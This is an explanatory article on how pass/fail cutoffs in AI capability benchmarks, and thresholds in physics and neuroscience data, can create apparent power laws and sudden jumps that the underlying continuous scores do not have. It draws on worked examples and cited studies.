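# Spurious power laws from pass/fail cutoffs in AI capability measurement

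## What happens when a graded performance is scored as pass or fail?

Developers and outside researchers measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking rule. They then plot the results against model size, the computing power used in training, the number of attempts allowed, or the calendar date. A straight line on such a plot encourages readers to extrapolate, and a sudden rise suggests that a system has gained an ability its predecessors lacked. But many of these plots show only the share of attempts that passed, and a finer measurement of each attempt was often discarded when it was marked pass or fail.

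The underlying score is the continuous measurement of an attempt before it is marked as a pass or fail. The cutoff is the score an attempt must reach to pass. The pass rate is the share of attempts or tasks that reach the cutoff. Continuous scoring means reporting the underlying score, or partial credit, instead of the pass rate.

### From a score to a verdict

Suppose an AI agent must make a program run faster without changing its output. The underlying score is the speed-up, which is the old running time divided by the new one. If the cutoff is 4, an agent that reaches 3.9 gets the same fail as one that achieves no speed-up, and an agent that reaches 4.1 gets the same pass as one that reaches 40.

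*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build on their own earlier code, scores its optimisation steps as pass or fail. The agent gets credit only if the program is correct and its speed-up beats that of a reference solution. In 88.2% of the steps that missed full credit, the program was correct but too slow. A reader who sees only the pass rate cannot tell these slow programs from broken ones.

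The cutoff also varies within a single task. For StringZilla, a library for processing text, the six steps have speed-up cutoffs of 9.9, 8.9, 4.6, 2.6, 21.5 and 24.0. An agent that managed a fivefold speed-up at every step would pass two of the six. Doubling the speed-up to tenfold would double the pass rate, to four of the six, but doubling it again to twentyfold would not change the pass rate.

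Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, showed that pass/fail verdicts stay the same under any transformation that keeps the scores in order and the cutoff fixed. With a cutoff of 4, for example, speed-ups of 3, 3.5 and 5 give two fails and a pass. Doubling each one's distance from the cutoff turns them into 2, 3 and 6, which give the same verdicts. Cole studied language models that judge other models' answers. Using scores fitted to answers from two mathematics and science benchmarks, Cole stretched the scale of one criterion at a time, 14 times in all. None of the stretches changed the pass/fail results, but all 14 were detectable once the judge could also give a middle grade. Cole constructed these stretches, and searches for an exactly invisible change that arose naturally found none. Even so, a verdict at one cutoff depends only on which side of it the score falls, so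 nobody can recover the growth of the underlying score from a pass rate without assuming something about how the scores are spread.

The same loss occurs in multiple-choice tests. A language model assigns a probability to each option, and the usual rule marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability. With two options, the cutoff is one half. If successive models raise the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.45, their score stays at zero, and the next model, at 0.55, passes. With four options, the cutoff is the probability of the most likely wrong option, which differs from question to question. Some researchers report the probability of the right answer directly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys this and other continuous measures.

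### Common cutoffs

Under exact match, the strictest familiar scoring rule, an answer passes only if it equals the reference answer, character for character or number for number. An answer with four of its five digits right scores zero, the same as a blank. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, among the benchmarks scored this way.

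In benchmarks of short programming problems, such as HumanEval and MBPP, a program must pass all of its unit tests, so one that passes nine out of ten is scored as a fail. Each unit test runs the code on a given input and compares the output with the expected one.

Other benchmarks take the cutoff from human performance. In *GSO* (2025), a set of software optimisation tasks, a pass means reaching 95% of the speed-up that a human programmer achieved on the same code. *GSO* also varies that fraction from 0, where any correct program passes, to 1, where the agent must match the human's speed-up. Success rates fell as the fraction rose, so a statement such as "the agent solves 5% of the tasks" is incomplete without the cutoff.

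*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on whole applications, reports the share of tasks passed at speed-up cutoffs of 1.25, 2, 5 and 10. In some of its raw results, the pass rate depends heavily on the cutoff. On GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules, three runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached speed-ups between 2.18 and 2.21, so all three pass at a cutoff of 2 and fail at 5. Changing only the build settings gave a speed-up of 2.23, so passing at 2 is not much of an achievement on this task. On QiboTN, a simulator of quantum circuits, the three runs ranged from 7.9 to 11.5. All three pass at a cutoff of 5. At a cutoff of 10, the lowest fails and the highest passes, so the pass rate is one third or two thirds, depending on the remaining run.

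### Cutoff and success level

The QiboTN runs also illustrate the difference between a cutoff and a success level. An agent's performance varies between attempts, so even with a fixed cutoff it has a probability of passing. Analysts often summarise that probability by choosing a success level, the share of attempts passed at which they read off a single figure. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a system by the length of task, in human working time, at which its fitted probability of success is 50%.

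Suppose an agent passes seven out of ten attempts at a task. The task counts as within the agent's reach at a success level of 50% but not at 80%, though the result of each attempt stays the same. Changing the cutoff for passing an attempt can turn some passes into fails, and it can change the pass rate by a different amount on every task. Finding the same trend at 50% and 80% therefore does not show that the trend would hold with a different cutoff.

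### Power laws, exponents and crossovers

A power law is a relation of the form y = A·x^b, where b is called the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A + b·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope b on log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A tenfold range is called a decade. When x increases by one decade, y is divided by 10 if b = −1 and by 100 if b = −2.

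Many curves follow one power law at small x and another at large x. The region where the curve changes from one to the other is called a crossover. The table compares a pure power law, y = 1,000,000/x, with a curve that has a crossover near x = 1,000, y = 1,000,000/(x·(1 + x/1,000)).

| x | Pure power law | Curve with a crossover | Slope of that curve since the row above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 999,001 | |
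| 10 | 100,000 | 99,010 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,091 | −1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | −1.26 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.09 | −1.74 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.099 | −1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | −2.00 |

An analyst with data from x = 1 to x = 100 would fit a slope of about −1.02 and find the line almost perfectly straight. This slope over the observed range is the apparent exponent. The asymptotic exponent, the slope in the limit of very large x, is −2. Extrapolating the fitted line to x = 1,000,000 would give about 0.76 where the true value is 0.001, which is more than 700 times too high. The only sign of this error in the first three rows is a few per cent of curvature.

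The two exponents can differ even without a cutoff. Test loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, falls towards a floor above zero as scale (parameters, data or training compute) increases. If the loss at scale x is 1 + 10/√x, it drops from 11 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 100. A straight log-log line through those two points has slope −0.37, although the part that shrinks, 10/√x, has slope −0.5. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving the floor out of the fit can easily produce exponents less than half their real values.

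### How much a straight line proves

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and some curves look straight over a long one. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a survey of the field, demonstrates this with 10,000 random numbers from a log-normal distribution, which is not a power law but a distribution whose logarithms follow a bell curve. A straight line fitted to the 5,112 numbers above 1, which span more than four orders of magnitude, still accounts for 96.2% of the variance on log-log axes.

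Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew samples of 100 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on log-log axes, and at that sample size their statistical test could not rule out a power law for any of them. They conclude that straightness is necessary for a power law but not sufficient, and recommend testing the fit and then comparing it with rival formulas. Barkeshli and colleagues make a similar comparison for language-model loss, and their results are much better evidence than a plot that looks straight. Power laws with a floor had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than exponential curves when fitted to loss as a function of data size, and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for model size.

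Both demonstrations concern how often values of different sizes occur, whereas an AI scaling curve relates two quantities, so the tests do not carry over unchanged. The same difficulty still arises, and pass rates make it worse. A common rule of thumb is that a power law should hold as a straight line over at least two decades on both axes. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and one that rises from 5% to 80% covers only 1.2 decades, however wide the range of models. Over one or two decades, a straight line describes the data reasonably well but is weak evidence of a power law.

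### Sudden abilities and the question about cutoffs

The best-known claim about the shape of AI curves is that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and added that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. On a plot, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. These models are long out of date, but according to Berti and colleagues the definition is still the most used in the academic literature.

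Wei and colleagues themselves suggested that scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. They wrote that requiring an exact match on a long answer may disguise small compounding gains as emergence. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The objection has some force, though the multiple-choice example above shows that gradual progress can be hidden even when the answer is one word.

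A pass/fail cutoff could make steady improvement look abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) considers an underlying score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale. Suppose four models, each ten times larger than the last, score 20, 30, 40 and 50. With a cutoff of 35, the first two fail and the last two pass. If individual attempts are normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 5 points, the pass rates are about 0.1%, 16%, 84% and 99.9%. The pass rate jumps by 68 percentage points between the second and third models, although the average score rises by the same 10 points at each step.

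Mathematics can show whether a cutoff can create a jump, as in this example, or a whole scaling region with its own slope, as Font-Clos, Pruessner and colleagues (2014) proved for a simple population process in *The perils of thresholding*. To find out whether cutoffs have shaped the curves that AI researchers publish, one has to examine the underlying scores for each curve.

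## How can a cutoff create a power law that the process does not have?

Physicists often have to decide when an event begins and ends in a signal that never fully stops. Radar can't detect the lightest rain, and the sun stays active between flares, so the observer chooses a threshold and counts only what rises above it. Font-Clos and colleagues calculated how this choice affects the statistics of the events. They used a model population simple enough to solve mathematically, so they could compare the exponent an observer would fit with the true exponent of the process.

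### A population seen only above a cutoff

In a critical birth-death process, each individual reproduces at rate 1/2 and dies at rate 1/2, so it waits one unit of time on average before doing one or the other. With n individuals, the next event comes after 1/n time units on average and is equally likely to be a birth or a death.

"Critical" means that births and deaths balance, so the average population stays at its starting value. Most populations die out, and the few survivors grow large enough to keep the average constant. A population that starts with one individual is still alive at time g with probability 2/(2 + g). The density of survival times, which is the probability of dying out per unit of time, therefore approaches 2/g² at large g. This is a power law with exponent −2, which physicists usually write as 2.

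Now suppose an observer can only see populations larger than a cutoff h, which physicists call a threshold. An event starts when the population rises from h to h + 1 and ends when it falls back to h, and its duration is the time in between. Setting h = 0 gives back the original process. The cutoff determines when events start and end, not whether they pass or fail, so the result is about durations and does not carry over directly to pass rates.

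With h = 100 and a sample of 1,000 simulated events, Font-Clos and colleagues fitted an exponent of 1.52, with a standard error of 0.03. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that 71% of artificial samples from the fitted power law matched it less well than the simulated events did, so the test gave no reason to doubt the fit. With ten billion events, the plot has two straight parts, with an exponent of 1.50 for durations between 0.01 and 1,000 and 2.00 for durations above about 200,000.

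The durations in the small sample do follow a power law, but its exponent is not that of the birth-death process. The goodness-of-fit test that Clauset and colleagues recommend for suspected power laws would not stop someone from confusing the two exponents.

### Changing the clock

The derivation replaces time with a count of births and deaths. Each birth or death moves the population up or down by one with equal probability, so the population follows an ordinary random walk. The event ends when the walk first returns to h. For large t, the probability that this happens at step t is proportional to t^(−3/2), whatever the value of h.

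The next step is to turn ticks back into time. When the population exceeds the cutoff by x, the average wait until the next tick is 1/(h + x). The duration g is the sum of these waits. Over an excursion of t ticks, x averages about √(πt/8), and putting this average into the formula for the wait gives

g ≈ t / (h + √(πt/8)).

At h = 100, an excursion of 100 ticks averages about 6 individuals above the cutoff and lasts about 100/106, or 0.94 time units. An excursion of a million ticks averages 627 above the cutoff and lasts about 1,380 time units. The second excursion has 10,000 times as many ticks but lasts only about 1,500 times as long, because births and deaths happen more often in a larger population.

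The rule P(g) = P(t)·dt/dg converts the probabilities by giving matching intervals of ticks and time the same probability. For short excursions, √(πt/8) is much smaller than h, so g ≈ t/h. Dividing t by a constant doesn't change the slope, so the density of durations falls as g^(−3/2).

For long excursions, √(πt/8) is much larger than h, so g ≈ √(8t/π), or t ≈ πg²/8. Then t^(−3/2) is proportional to g^(−3) and dt/dg is proportional to g, so their product falls as g^(−2), the same as without a cutoff.

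This derivation uses the wait at the average population as a shortcut for the average wait. Font-Clos and colleagues also did the fuller calculation, which confirms both exponents and gives the constants.

| Duration g | Density of durations | Range at h = 100 |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Much shorter than 1/h | (h + 1)/2 | below 0.01 |
| Between 1/h and 8πh | g^(−3/2)/√(2πh) | 0.01 to 2,513 |
| Much longer than 8πh | 2g^(−2) | above 2,513 |

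The density is flat at very short durations because half of all events end at the first tick. The crossover at 8πh is the duration at which the formulas in the last two rows give the same value. The shortcut gets the exponents right but puts the crossover at 16h/π, which is too short by a factor of five (about 500 instead of 2,513 at h = 100). The last formula does not contain h, so very long events are equally common whatever the cutoff. At h = 100, however, the region that the cutoff creates extends over 5.4 decades before that formula applies.

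### Why the true exponent is hidden

The birth-death process has multiplicative noise, meaning the size of its random fluctuations depends on its current value. A population of 200 has twice as many births and deaths per unit of time as a population of 100. But an excursion from 100 to 110 raises that rate by only 10%. So near a high cutoff, the fluctuations are nearly constant in size, like the additive noise of a plain random walk.

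The difference becomes important once the population is about twice the cutoff. On average, this takes an excursion of 8h²/π ticks, or about 25,000 at h = 100, and few excursions last that long.

The exponent of 3/2 is therefore the one a random walk produces. Any process that is equally likely to move up or down, and moves at a nearly constant rate close to the cutoff, would produce the same exponent. Such processes may behave quite differently near zero, and we could not distinguish them by the fitted slope.

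Font-Clos and colleagues proved this only for the birth-death process, though they expect it to hold for other processes with multiplicative noise. They also point to a similar pattern in series of events where the gaps vary so much that the average gap is infinite. Deleting events at random from such a series produces two power laws in the gap lengths. The power law for long gaps keeps the original exponent, and it begins at longer gaps as more events are deleted.

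### How many events it takes

Integrating 2g^(−2) from the crossover onwards gives the share of events that last longer, which is about 1/(4πh).

| Cutoff h | Crossover | Share of events beyond it | Expected number in a sample of 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 503 | 1 in 251 | 4 |
| 100 | 2,513 | 1 in 1,257 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 125,664 | 1 in 62,832 | 0.02 |

The sample has to grow in proportion to h to keep the same number of events beyond the crossover. Measuring the exponent of 2 requires many more events, because the slope approaches −2 slowly. According to the shortcut formula, the slope is −1.56 at g = 1.3h, −1.85 at 23h and −1.98 at 252h. At h = 100, the fit that gave an exponent of 2.00 starts at a duration of about 200,000, and only about 1 event in 100,000 lasts that long.

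In the simulations, the true exponent appeared only with at least ten million events at h = 20, and with about ten billion at h = 5,000. Smaller samples also produced exponents between 1.5 and 2, which belong to neither region. All of these fits covered at least two decades of durations, so they would have passed the usual rule of thumb. Few experiments could collect enough events to recover the true exponent. Even in simulation, resolving the crossover clearly at h = 100 took about 1,810 hours of processor time, and this time grows with the square of h.

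### The data collapse

Repeating the fit at another cutoff may not expose the artefact. Changing the cutoff moves the crossover, but the first region has the same exponent of 3/2 for any h above about 10. Small samples at h = 100 and h = 1,000 would therefore agree, and both would be misleading.

Font-Clos and colleagues use this in a data collapse, which rescales curves taken at different cutoffs so that they fall on a single curve. They multiply the density by g² and plot the result against g/h. For example, the density is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ when g and h are both 100, and 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ when both are 1,000. In both cases, multiplying by g² gives 0.40 and g/h is 1, so the two points coincide.

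The combined curve rises with a slope of 1/2 and levels off at 2 once g/h is well above 8π, or about 25. The original exponent holds in the level part, and the cutoff created the rising part. If the process itself caused the bend, the bend would stay at the same duration at every cutoff, and dividing by h would separate the curves.

When the process is unknown, one can assume that the density has the form g^(−γ)·G(g/h^D), where G is some function, and look for values of γ and D that line up the curves. Here those values are γ = 2 and D = 1. But if every sample stops short of the crossover, they are not unique, because γ = 2.5 and D = 1/2 line up the g^(−3/2) regions equally well. The method therefore needs some data from beyond the crossover and several cutoffs, which for an AI benchmark means keeping the underlying scores.

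### Additive noise

Applying a cutoff to a plain random walk does not change its power-law exponents. *The effect of thresholding on temporal avalanche statistics* (Laurson, Illa and Alava, 2008) applied cutoffs to random walks that start at zero and end when they return to it. It treated each excursion above the cutoff as an avalanche, the physics term for a burst of activity. At every cutoff, the exponent was 3/2 for durations and 4/3 for sizes, measured as the area between the curve and the cutoff. The steps of a random walk are the same at every height, so raising the cutoff does not change how long excursions above it last.

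But even with additive noise, a cutoff can create a power law in the waiting times between events. Laurson and colleagues separated their excursions with random gaps averaging 100 time steps. Without a cutoff, the waiting times had an exponential distribution, as expected for independent events. As the cutoff rose, the distribution turned into a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. The cutoff had split single excursions into several events, and the dips between these events follow the same statistics as the excursions above the cutoff. An analyst would mistake the pieces of one excursion for separate events that make each other more likely.

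Janićević, Laurson and colleagues found the same change in a laboratory experiment (*Inter-event correlations from avalanches hiding below the detection threshold*, 2016). They drove a crack through a transparent acrylic block at an average of 10.2 micrometres per second and filmed its jerky advance. With a very low cutoff on the crack's speed, the waiting times were close to exponential. With higher cutoffs, they followed a power law with an exponent of 1.52, close to the exponent of 1.53 for durations.

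The cutoff also distorted the relation between the size and duration of the bursts. Theory predicts that average size grows as duration to the power 1.8, and the experiment matched this only for cutoffs far below the average speed. Experimenters commonly set the cutoff close to the average, where it yields the most events. Janićević and colleagues suggest varying the cutoff to check whether clustered events are fragments of one avalanche, and they think some earthquakes may be such fragments. They warn that other mechanisms can cause clustering and that strong measurement noise changes the exponents. In the random-walk simulations, added noise raised the waiting-time exponent from 1.5 to about 2, which Laurson and colleagues could not explain.

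In one model, even the lowest possible cutoff has an effect. Savolainen, Laurson and Alava (2022), in *Effect of thresholding on avalanches and their clustering*, simulated an elastic line of 131,072 points that catches on random obstacles as it moves. A cutoff of a single moving point was enough to start a power law in the waiting times. It also produced a burst of apparent aftershocks, small events that follow a larger one at a declining rate, as after an earthquake. This decline did not appear without a cutoff.

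The exponents for size and duration also rose, by roughly 10% at cutoffs close to the average activity during an avalanche. In a sandpile model, where overloaded sites pass grains to their neighbours, Laurson and colleagues saw the duration exponent rise from 1.5 to 1.63. But in the birth-death process, the cutoff lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5. An analyst who suspects a cutoff effect therefore cannot assume its direction.

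### Measuring size from the wrong baseline

A related artefact comes from how avalanche size is defined. Size can mean the area between the signal and the cutoff, or the whole area between the signal and zero. Neuroscientists use both definitions, and *Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* compares them.

*Timeseries thresholding and the definition of avalanche size* (Villegas, di Santo and colleagues, 2019) compares two measures of avalanche size, the area above the cutoff and the area down to zero, on a random walk with a weak pull towards its average. The walk's noise is additive, so the cutoff does not affect the durations. For an avalanche of duration T, the area above a cutoff θ is on average c·T^(3/2), where c is a constant. Measuring down to zero adds a rectangle of area θT, so the average total is c·T^(3/2) + θT.

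In short avalanches the rectangle makes up most of the total, so size is proportional to duration and has the same exponent, 3/2. In long avalanches the T^(3/2) term is larger, and the size exponent is the correct 4/3. As in the birth-death process, the crossover shifts to larger avalanches as the cutoff rises. The pull towards the average also limits how long avalanches can last, so the region with the correct exponent may never appear.

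The false value is easy to misread because 3/2 is also the size exponent of a critical branching process, in which each active unit sets off one other on average. The birth-death process is a version of this. The table lists the exponents for size and duration, along with γ, the power of duration with which average size grows. (This γ is not the one in the data collapse.)

| Process and measurement | Size | Duration | γ |
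|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Critical branching process, no cutoff | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random walk, size measured from the cutoff | 4/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Random walk, size measured from zero, high cutoff | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |

Villegas and colleagues advise checking all three exponents and the relation between them, which should be γ = (duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1). In the last row, γ = 1 reveals the artefact because it fits neither process. Checking the relation alone would not reveal it, because all three rows satisfy the relation. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* similarly reports that, in simulations of a different neural model, the size and duration exponents fell as the cutoff rose while the relation still held.

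### Neuronal avalanches

Recordings of brain tissue contain bursts of activity that neuroscientists call neuronal avalanches. Many studies have found power-law exponents near 3/2 for avalanche size and 2 for duration, and some researchers conclude that the brain operates close to a critical point, where activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads without limit. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of this idea across living systems, lists the choice of cutoff among the ambiguities in dividing a continuous signal into separate events.

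The closest parallel to the birth-death result comes from a simulated network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in *Critical behaviour of the stochastic Wilson-Cowan model* (de Candia, Sarracino and colleagues, 2021). With a cutoff of zero, the measured exponents were 1.54 for size and 2.04 for duration. Moving the cutoff to the average firing rate changed them to 4/3 and 3/2, the values for a random walk. Measuring size from zero instead of from the cutoff then brought the size exponent back up to 3/2, as Villegas and colleagues had predicted. The noise in this model is multiplicative, meaning that it grows with the network's activity, and the duration exponent changes from 2 to 3/2 just as it does in the birth-death process. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to one very simple model, though it too comes from a simulation.

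Five years before the birth-death proof, Touboul and Destexhe (2009), in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?*, analysed electrical signals from eight pairs of electrodes in the brains of awake cats. With a high cutoff, the distribution of avalanche sizes looked like a power law on log-log axes, but with a low cutoff an exponential curve fitted better. The apparent power law remained after they randomly shuffled the times of the peaks, which destroys any real avalanches.

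Unlike the power law in the birth-death process, this one did not hold up under stricter statistical tests. An exponential described the data better than a power law when Touboul and Destexhe defined size as the summed height of the peaks, and the comparison was inconclusive when they used the number of peaks. Data from a simulated network known to be critical clearly passed the same tests. Touboul and Destexhe caution that a low cutoff lets in peaks unrelated to neurons firing, which could make a true power law look exponential.

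Other recordings support a real power law. *Irregular spiking of pyramidal neurons organizes as scale-invariant neuronal avalanches* reports that avalanche sizes in awake animals followed a power law at a range of cutoffs. This alone would not rule out an artefact, since the false exponent of 3/2 in the birth-death process is also the same at every high cutoff. The durations are more informative because their exponent, which was between 1.7 and 2.2 depending on time-bin width, was mostly closer to the branching-process value of 2 than to the 3/2 that a high cutoff would produce.

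## When can a pass rate follow a power law that the underlying score does not?

The birth-death result is about durations, whereas AI scaling curves plot pass rates against scale. No published study appears to have applied the result to AI curves, and its exponents of 3/2 and 2 have no direct meaning for them. Extending the warning to AI requires a new argument based on how pass rates arise. They can come from a noisy score with one cutoff, a chain of steps that must all succeed, or a set of tasks with different cutoffs. The worked examples for each case use invented numbers.

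### A noisy score and one cutoff

Suppose the underlying score of an attempt is a·ln(s) plus a random amount, where s is the scale and a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in scale then adds about 2.3a points to the average score. An attempt passes if its score reaches the cutoff τ, which requires the random amount to be at least τ − a·ln(s).

If the random part follows an exponential distribution with mean b, it exceeds a value y with probability e^(−y/b). Putting the shortfall in place of y gives

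pass rate = e^(−(τ − a·ln s)/b) = e^(−τ/b)·s^(a/b).

This is an exact power law with exponent a/b, although the underlying score grows only logarithmically. It holds until a·ln(s) reaches τ, where every attempt passes.

For example, when a = 1, b = 2 and τ = 6, the pass rate rises from 5% at s = 1 to 50% at s = 100, following a straight line with slope 0.5 on a log-log plot. The average score rises from 2.0 to 6.6 over the same range. An analyst who saw only the pass rate might conclude that ability grows with the square root of scale, when it grows by 2.3 points with each tenfold increase in scale.

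The exponent depends on the noise as much as on the rate of progress. Halving b to 1 doubles the slope to 1, although the average score rises as fast as before. So if two developers' models improve at the same rate, the developer whose models perform more consistently will report the steeper curve. With b at 2, raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 lowers the pass rate at s = 1 to 1.8% but leaves the slope at 0.5, so repeating the analysis at another cutoff would seem to confirm the exponent.

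The formula also covers the sudden jump that Zhao illustrates with the same logarithmic score. With b = 0.1, the slope is 10, and the pass rate rises from 1% to 100% while the scale grows by less than 60%. The power law and the jump differ only in how large the noise is compared with the progress.

The formula also applies to scores that multiply, such as speed-ups. If the typical speed-up grows as s^0.2 and attempts vary by a random factor with a power-law tail, the logarithm of the speed-up has the form above with a = 0.2. Both the speed-up and the pass rate then follow power laws, but with b = 0.4, the pass rate's exponent is 0.5, two and a half times that of the speed-up.

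When a score grows as a·ln(s), the pass rate follows an exact power law only if the noise has an exponential tail. With Gaussian noise, the pass rate is Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve below z, where z = (average score − cutoff)/σ and σ is the standard deviation. The pass rate's local slope on log-log axes is (a/σ)·φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The table compares the exponential noise from the worked example with Gaussian noise, both with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, again using a cutoff of 6.

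| Scale s | Average score | Pass rate, exponential noise | Local slope | Pass rate, Gaussian noise | Local slope |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0% | 0.50 | 2.3% | 1.19 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 15.7% | 0.50 | 19.8% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 49.8% | 0.50 | 61.9% | 0.31 |

A straight line through the first and last Gaussian points has a slope of 0.72, which is accurate only in the middle of the range. The slope also depends on the cutoff. At s = 10, it is 0.70 with a cutoff of 6 and 1.12 with a cutoff of 8. Repeating the analysis with a second cutoff would therefore reveal the artefact under Gaussian noise, but not under exponential noise.

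Analysts of real benchmarks often assume a shape between these two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a benchmark score as a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) supports that choice, finding smooth S-shaped curves when it plots many more models on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent.

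The lower end of a logistic curve is almost exponential. If capability grows with the logarithm of scale, the pass rate therefore starts out close to a power law, and its local slope on log-log axes is the initial slope multiplied by (1 − pass rate). The slope is still at 90% of its initial value when the pass rate is 10%, and has halved by 50%. The exponential case can therefore arise approximately in practice, but its visible range is short. The lowest nonzero pass rate that a single run on 100 tasks can register is 1%, so the line looks straight for only about one decade, from 1% to 10%.

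All of this assumes that results scatter around a single average, which is not always true. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, and the clusters remained after a continuous error score replaced exact match. On those tasks, the pass rate averaged over seeds mostly reflects how many runs landed in the better cluster, and none of the formulas above describes how that number grows with scale.

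### A chain of steps that must all succeed

Many tasks count as passed only if every step is right. If each of r steps succeeds with probability q, given that the earlier ones did, the pass rate is q^r. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that its derivative with respect to q is r·q^(r−1), so near q = 1 a small increase in q raises the pass rate by about r times as much. With 50 steps, raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the pass rate from 0.5% to 60.5%.

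Plotting the pass rate against scale requires a formula for how q improves. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) assumes that a step succeeds with probability exp(−c·s^(−α)), so the loss per step, c·s^(−α), falls as a power law. Multiplying the probabilities of r such steps gives a pass rate of exp(−r·c·s^(−α)). The table shows a worked example with c = 1 and α = 0.5.

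| Scale s | One step | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 85.4% | 20.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 85.4% |

The loss per step shrinks by the same factor, 3.2, from each row to the next. A researcher who tested the 50-step task on the three smallest models would see almost no passes, since even the third model passes only about one attempt in 150. The next two models pass 21% and 61% of attempts, which looks like a sudden new ability.

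Zhao and Ren describe longer chains as having sharper thresholds. This is true when the pass rate is plotted against q. Whether it holds when the pass rate is plotted against the logarithm of scale depends on how q improves with scale, and it is false if the loss per step follows a power law. The 50-step column repeats the 5-step column two rows further down. Ten times as many steps multiply the required scale by 10^(1/α), here 100, but don't make the rise steeper. The longer task looks more abrupt because a longer flat stretch comes before the rise.

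The pass rate takes 1.34/α decades of scale to rise from 10% to 90%, regardless of the number of steps. In the worked example, this is 2.7 decades. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how the average loss of Pythia, a family of open language models, falls with the number of parameters, and found an exponent of 0.083. If the loss per step fell that slowly, the rise would take 16 decades. The fit leaves out the floor of the loss, which lowers the fitted exponent, but even an exponent four times as large would spread the rise over four decades. A rise within one decade needs an exponent of about 1.3. Multiplying steps can therefore explain a jump only on tasks where reliability improves much faster than average loss.

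A chain of steps does not produce a true power law in the pass rate, because the local slope on a log-log plot changes with the pass rate. The slope is −α·ln(pass rate), where α is the exponent of the loss, so it is 4.6α at a pass rate of 1%, 2.3α at 10% and 0.7α at 50%. But a straight line fitted between 1% and 10% would have a slope of 3.3α.

If the model holds, the correct exponent can be read from the negative logarithm of the pass rate. This equals r·c·s^(−α), which is a straight line of slope −α on log-log axes for any number of steps. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* uses this transformation and proves that the line bends if the steps improve at different rates. Suppose some steps contribute s^(−0.2) to the total loss and others contribute 10·s^(−0.8). The apparent exponent is 0.75 at s = 1, 0.43 at s = 100 and 0.22 at s = 10,000, because the slowest-improving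 steps come to make up most of the remaining loss. The line bends the other way if a model has several methods for the same task and the best one determines its success.

According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the formula with a constant error rate requires that steps fail independently and that the final answer be correct only when every step is. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes violates the second condition. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the formula with results on a collection of mathematical problems solved by programming, using human time in place of the number of steps. The models' results are close to the formula's predictions, even though these problems often depend on finding one mathematical shortcut rather than completing a long derivation without error. A good fit is therefore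 weak evidence that errors accumulate step by step.

The same model gives a power law for task length at a fixed success level. If each step fails with a small probability ε, the pass rate is 50% for a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to 693. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that this turns an error rate, which cannot fall below zero, into a length that can grow without limit. If ε falls as s^(−α), the length grows as s^α, so the exponent depends on how fast the error rate per step falls and is the same at every success level.

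### Many tasks with different cutoffs

Most benchmarks combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model's loss on a task at scale x is L∞ + C·x^(−α), where L∞ is the floor that it approaches, and the task passes once the loss has fallen to a cutoff ε. Solving for x gives the scale at which the task passes:

x = (C/(ε − L∞))^(1/α).

The difference ε − L∞ is the margin between the cutoff and the floor. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, uses this formula to warn against overinterpreting the order in which abilities appear, since changing any of the four quantities can change that order.

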